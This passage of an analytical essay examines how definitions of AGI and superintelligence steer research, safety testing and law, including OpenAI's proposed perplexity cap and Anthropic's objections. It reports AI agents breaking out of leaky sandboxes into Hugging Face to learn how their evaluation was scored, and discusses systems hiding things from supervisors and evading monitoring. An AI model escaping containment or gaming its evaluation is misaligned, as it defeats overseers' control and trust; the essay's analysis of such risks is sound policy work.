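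Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a "goal lottery," in which luck or incentives lead people to adopt goals with little scientific or social merit. For decades, many researchers neglected neural networks while industry invested in expert systems, programs that rely on hand-written rules. Neural networks recovered in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the pursuit of top benchmark scores is similar, because high scores bring money and reputation even when they are a poor measure of performance in real use. They doubt that ARC's benefits outweigh this problem.

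A goal as large as AGI also limits who can take part in the research. Few universities can afford the computing power, so the companies that can afford it have more say over the field's goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the single goal of AGI with many specific ones and letting more disciplines and affected communities help choose them.

Researchers could instead keep AGI as the goal and define it better. They concede that the definition from Morris and colleagues avoids some of the problems, and that other definitions might too. But people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and the word attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. If the field must have a shared goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, so researchers would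 still need to break it down into specific goals.

Goldfeder and colleagues make the narrower complaint that too many researchers use the same method. "Homogeneity kills research," they write. Because so many people work on LLMs, the best tools and benchmarks suit LLMs, which gives the next researcher a reason to work on LLMs too. The field can then get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the results worse, although a very different method might eventually do better.

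The distribution of funding gives this worry some support. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that investors are committing trillions of dollars to leading LLM developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. AMI's funding round, though very large for a new company, is about a thousandth of a trillion dollars.

It is less clear that a shared definition caused the concentration. Researchers working on ARC-AGI had the same target, yet they tried tiny networks, evolved programs and LLMs. Goldfeder and colleagues consider clear measurement one of the strongest drivers of progress, and they want to replace AGI with another single goal. They hope SAI would encourage variety because different systems would specialise in different tasks. But if researchers agreed on one test of learning speed, many might copy whichever method did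 best on it.

### Cause or justification

The opposing view is that laboratories build what works and what sells, then choose a definition that fits. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft state different aims, but all develop LLMs. OpenAI has used several definitions without obviously changing its methods each time. If a company can claim progress under whichever definition suits its latest model, that definition probably didn't determine what the company built.

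O'Brien notes that people often define "world model" according to the technology they hope to build, such as robots or interactive games. Fei-Fei Li's and LeCun's definitions, for example, each suit their author's company. Li founded World Labs, which makes explorable three-dimensional scenes, and she writes that world models learn the structure of space and time, including how light falls on a surface and how a garden looks from a new angle. LeCun's company is trying to build systems that plan, and his definition is about an agent predicting the consequences of its actions.

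The dates also leave room for the suspicion that SAI was chosen as a goal to fit an existing method. LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022. The paper that introduced SAI, and presented world models as a promising way to reach it, appeared in February 2026, a month before AMI's launch. But LeCun may equally have chosen the method because he already thought of intelligence in this way, in which case the paper only put into print a belief that had been directing his work for years.

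Researchers can change direction for reasons that have little to do with definitions. Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he left Brown University to found Overworld, a world-model company. He wanted a subject with more left to discover, and told O'Brien that fundamental research on LLMs was over and that "now it's just applications".

Chollet's definition is the clearest case of one that came before the research, since he published it in 2019, years before people developed most of the methods for his test. LeCun's departure from Meta is also some evidence that beliefs about intelligence affect research, because he left a senior position to work on a less proven approach. Choices that require people to give something up are more informative than mission statements. A laboratory dropping a profitable line of work because it did badly under the laboratory's own definition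 would be even stronger evidence.

Testers could check whether developers put special effort into a famous benchmark by creating two tests of the same ability, publishing one and keeping the other secret, including its format. Suppose models initially score 10% on both. Scores of 60% on the public test and 55% on the secret one a year later would mean the models had improved generally, while 60% and 15% would mean developers had mostly trained for the public test. Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 with no gain on the Intelligence Index fits either explanation, because the index may not measure what Astra got better at. The private ARC-AGI-3 games can't distinguish between the two, because developers knew the format from the public games.

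Even a clear result wouldn't explain why a company chose that test. Finding out would require internal records of how it divided computing power and staff between projects before and after it adopted a definition. The best evidence would be a plan, written before the results were known, that named the score the company cared about and the project it would cancel if that score didn't improve.

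## How the chosen definition directs safety work and limits

Safety researchers can only test for dangers they have thought of, and each kind of definition draws their attention to different dangers. Lawmakers face the further difficulty that a law against superintelligence has to specify what it forbids.

### Dangers and warning signs

People who define superintelligence by general ability worry about a system that can outthink everyone, including the people meant to control it. Under this definition, the warning sign is a machine that overtakes experts in one field after another. But a single remaining weakness can keep a system from qualifying, so it could become dangerous before it meets the definition. Laboratories therefore also test for particular dangerous skills, such as hacking.

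Economic definitions direct attention to lost jobs and falling wages. Both can lag behind the technology because employers take time to adopt it, and neither provides information about a model that a laboratory keeps for its own use. Kolt, who defines superintelligence by both cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, describes a sign that could appear earlier. In one scenario, a founder has AI agents research a market, build a prototype and write a pitch to investors without supervision. If one agent copies data illegally and another exaggerates the sales forecast, it is unclear who is liable, because the agents are not legal persons. Agents could also sign contracts, go to court and help write laws, so people could lose control of institutions as well as income.

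This could happen without smarter models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. A limit on each model's intelligence would not affect this trend.

Supporters of world models see long-term planning as the main danger. A system that can simulate the results of its actions over months could reach a harmful goal through steps that each look innocent. Warning signs include longer time horizons and accurate predictions about people. Yuan and Chua's False-Belief Test checks whether a system can keep track of what someone else hasn't seen. A system that passes may also be able to track what its supervisors haven't seen, which it would need to do to hide something from them.

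Designers using LeCun's architecture could also add a safety measure by giving harm to people a very high intrinsic cost, which learning can't change. The planner would then reject any plan that the world model predicted would hurt someone. This would only cover harms that the designers had thought of and the world model could predict.

If superintelligence is defined by the ability to learn, tests before release can be misleading even if they are accurate. Suppose two models each succeed at 5% of hacking tasks. After studying ten worked examples, one succeeds at 8% and the other at 60%. Testers using an ordinary test would rate them equally dangerous on release day. Testers who cared about learning speed would measure performance before and after practice, and keep testing after release.

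### LeCun and the leaky sandboxes

LeCun told Fortune in October 2026 that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that LeCun also had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents got out of control, such as the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did what people had asked, and the fault lay with "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them.

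This fits his belief that LLMs are not on the way to real intelligence, but the argument is about computer security and would apply to any system. He is probably right that better isolation would have prevented the break-in. His claim that the agents were doing what they were asked is weaker, because METR investigated and found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

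The opposing view is that capability creates risk whatever produces it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". An aligned system pursues the goals its makers intended, but people might still be unable to follow its reasons or notice a mistake.

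Sandboxes illustrate this view, because one that holds a mediocre hacker may not hold an excellent one. Security has to improve as models do, and a break-in does the same damage whether or not the intruder has a world model. LeCun's beliefs about mechanism matter more for forecasting. Ordinary security work may be enough to contain LLMs if they level off soon, but if they keep improving, their developers will need to keep finding and closing security holes before the models find them.

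### Bans and bills

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

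This is a capability definition much like Bostrom's. It doesn't specify whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together. Genewein and colleagues' ASI, which outperforms large groups of experts, falls between the two. A development ban based on this definition is also difficult to enforce, because it has to stop a project before the system has the forbidden abilities. Regulators would therefore need something they could check during training, such as the amount of computing power used.

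The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" by three characteristics. The system can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and it could modify itself in ways that get around human control. The bill requires much less intelligence than the Statement does, since a system that only matched people would meet the second criterion. The third characteristic is a danger rather than a level of ability, so a system that met the Statement's definition but couldn't modify itself would not be a superintelligence under the bill.

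Other laws avoid the problem by describing harmful conduct. Kolt notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act refer to AI models acting in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did the same. A court can apply that test without deciding how intelligent the model is, but usually only after something has gone wrong or nearly has.

The US government has since made the term "superintelligence" less useful. On 29 September 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the legal definition of AI did not change. In federal documents the term can now cover a spam filter, so an American rule about Super Intelligence may have nothing to do with systems that surpass people.

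### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the idea of capping how fast the most advanced AI improves each year. It also proposed an international agency to inspect projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, but did not explain how to measure capability. It argued that trying to stop superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult.

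By 30 November 2026 the emphasis had shifted to limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which Altman and Brockman argued for in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their two principles, as summarised in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

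They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their metric was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness what it has learned. He proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

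For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and lower is better for both.

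OpenAI measures this loss on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A model can be used to compress text, and the newer one would compress the same code into 23% less space.

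The test measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning and other later training. It needs no list of tasks, and no model can make it obsolete by reaching a perfect score, because all text is partly unpredictable. But nobody knows how low the loss can go, so the test can't show how much room for improvement is left.

### What a limit on loss would have stopped

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

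One is that loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

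Kaplan also objects that developers can change a model's perplexity through their choice of training data or test format. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell a subtler one from an honest change in training methods.

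His remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Rewarding a model for results can teach it to get the reward in ways its developers didn't intend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn how they were being scored suggest how such training could go wrong.

Larsen and colleagues think pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems despite the cap. They also worry that capabilities could jump if the cap ended, or if somebody stole the methods that companies had discovered but couldn't use while it was in force. They still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would provide more time and others could add to it.

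Each company currently tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. A shared set of test data would largely solve this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make one. Shared data wouldn't help with reinforcement learning, where setting a limit requires a second measurement after all the training is finished.

Kaplan and OpenAI also worry about somewhat different dangers. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people, whereas Kaplan wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He therefore proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has also adopted a limit on the self-improvement process. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before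 using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This rule does not require a threshold for superintelligence, although two weeks may be too short to find a well-hidden problem.

### Which definitions perplexity suits

Perplexity fits the general-ability view best. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, relies on predicting its observations, and better prediction of varied data is a step toward that ability. But the Legg-Hutter score depends on successful action, so Legg and Hutter's objection that the C-Test only tests prediction also applies to perplexity.

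The measure also lacks a useful human baseline, a serious gap in a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next token. By this standard, LLMs became superhuman long before they could do a person's job. A limit would have to be set indirectly, by finding out what models can do at each level of loss, and past experience isn't encouraging. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

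Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to any single scale because nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. That is a good reason to distrust the comparison with IQ, but a limit doesn't need to measure intelligence. Drink-driving laws use blood alcohol concentration because it predicts accidents well enough, even though driving ability has many parts. Perplexity would need the same kind of evidence connecting it to particular dangers.

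If superintelligence is defined by valuable work, measuring a model before it learns to carry out tasks is too early, because employers pay for the finished agent. That agent may also be one of many. Genewein and colleagues consider large collectives of AI agents one possible route to superintelligence, and a company could build such a collective from models that each stay within the limit.

The proposed limit on perplexity fits the world-model view even less well. Predicting text can require a model of what the text is about, as the taxi and Othello networks showed, but a JEPA predicts summaries of video and assigns no probabilities to words, so it has no perplexity to limit. If LeCun is right about the best route to superintelligence, the proposal would restrain the laboratories on the slower route but not his own company.

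Defining superintelligence by learning ability requires a measure other than loss, which shows how much a model has already absorbed. A company can lower loss by adding data without making the model learn more efficiently. Testers could give the model documents on a subject absent from its training and measure how quickly its predictions improve as it reads. Two models that start with the same loss could improve at very different rates.
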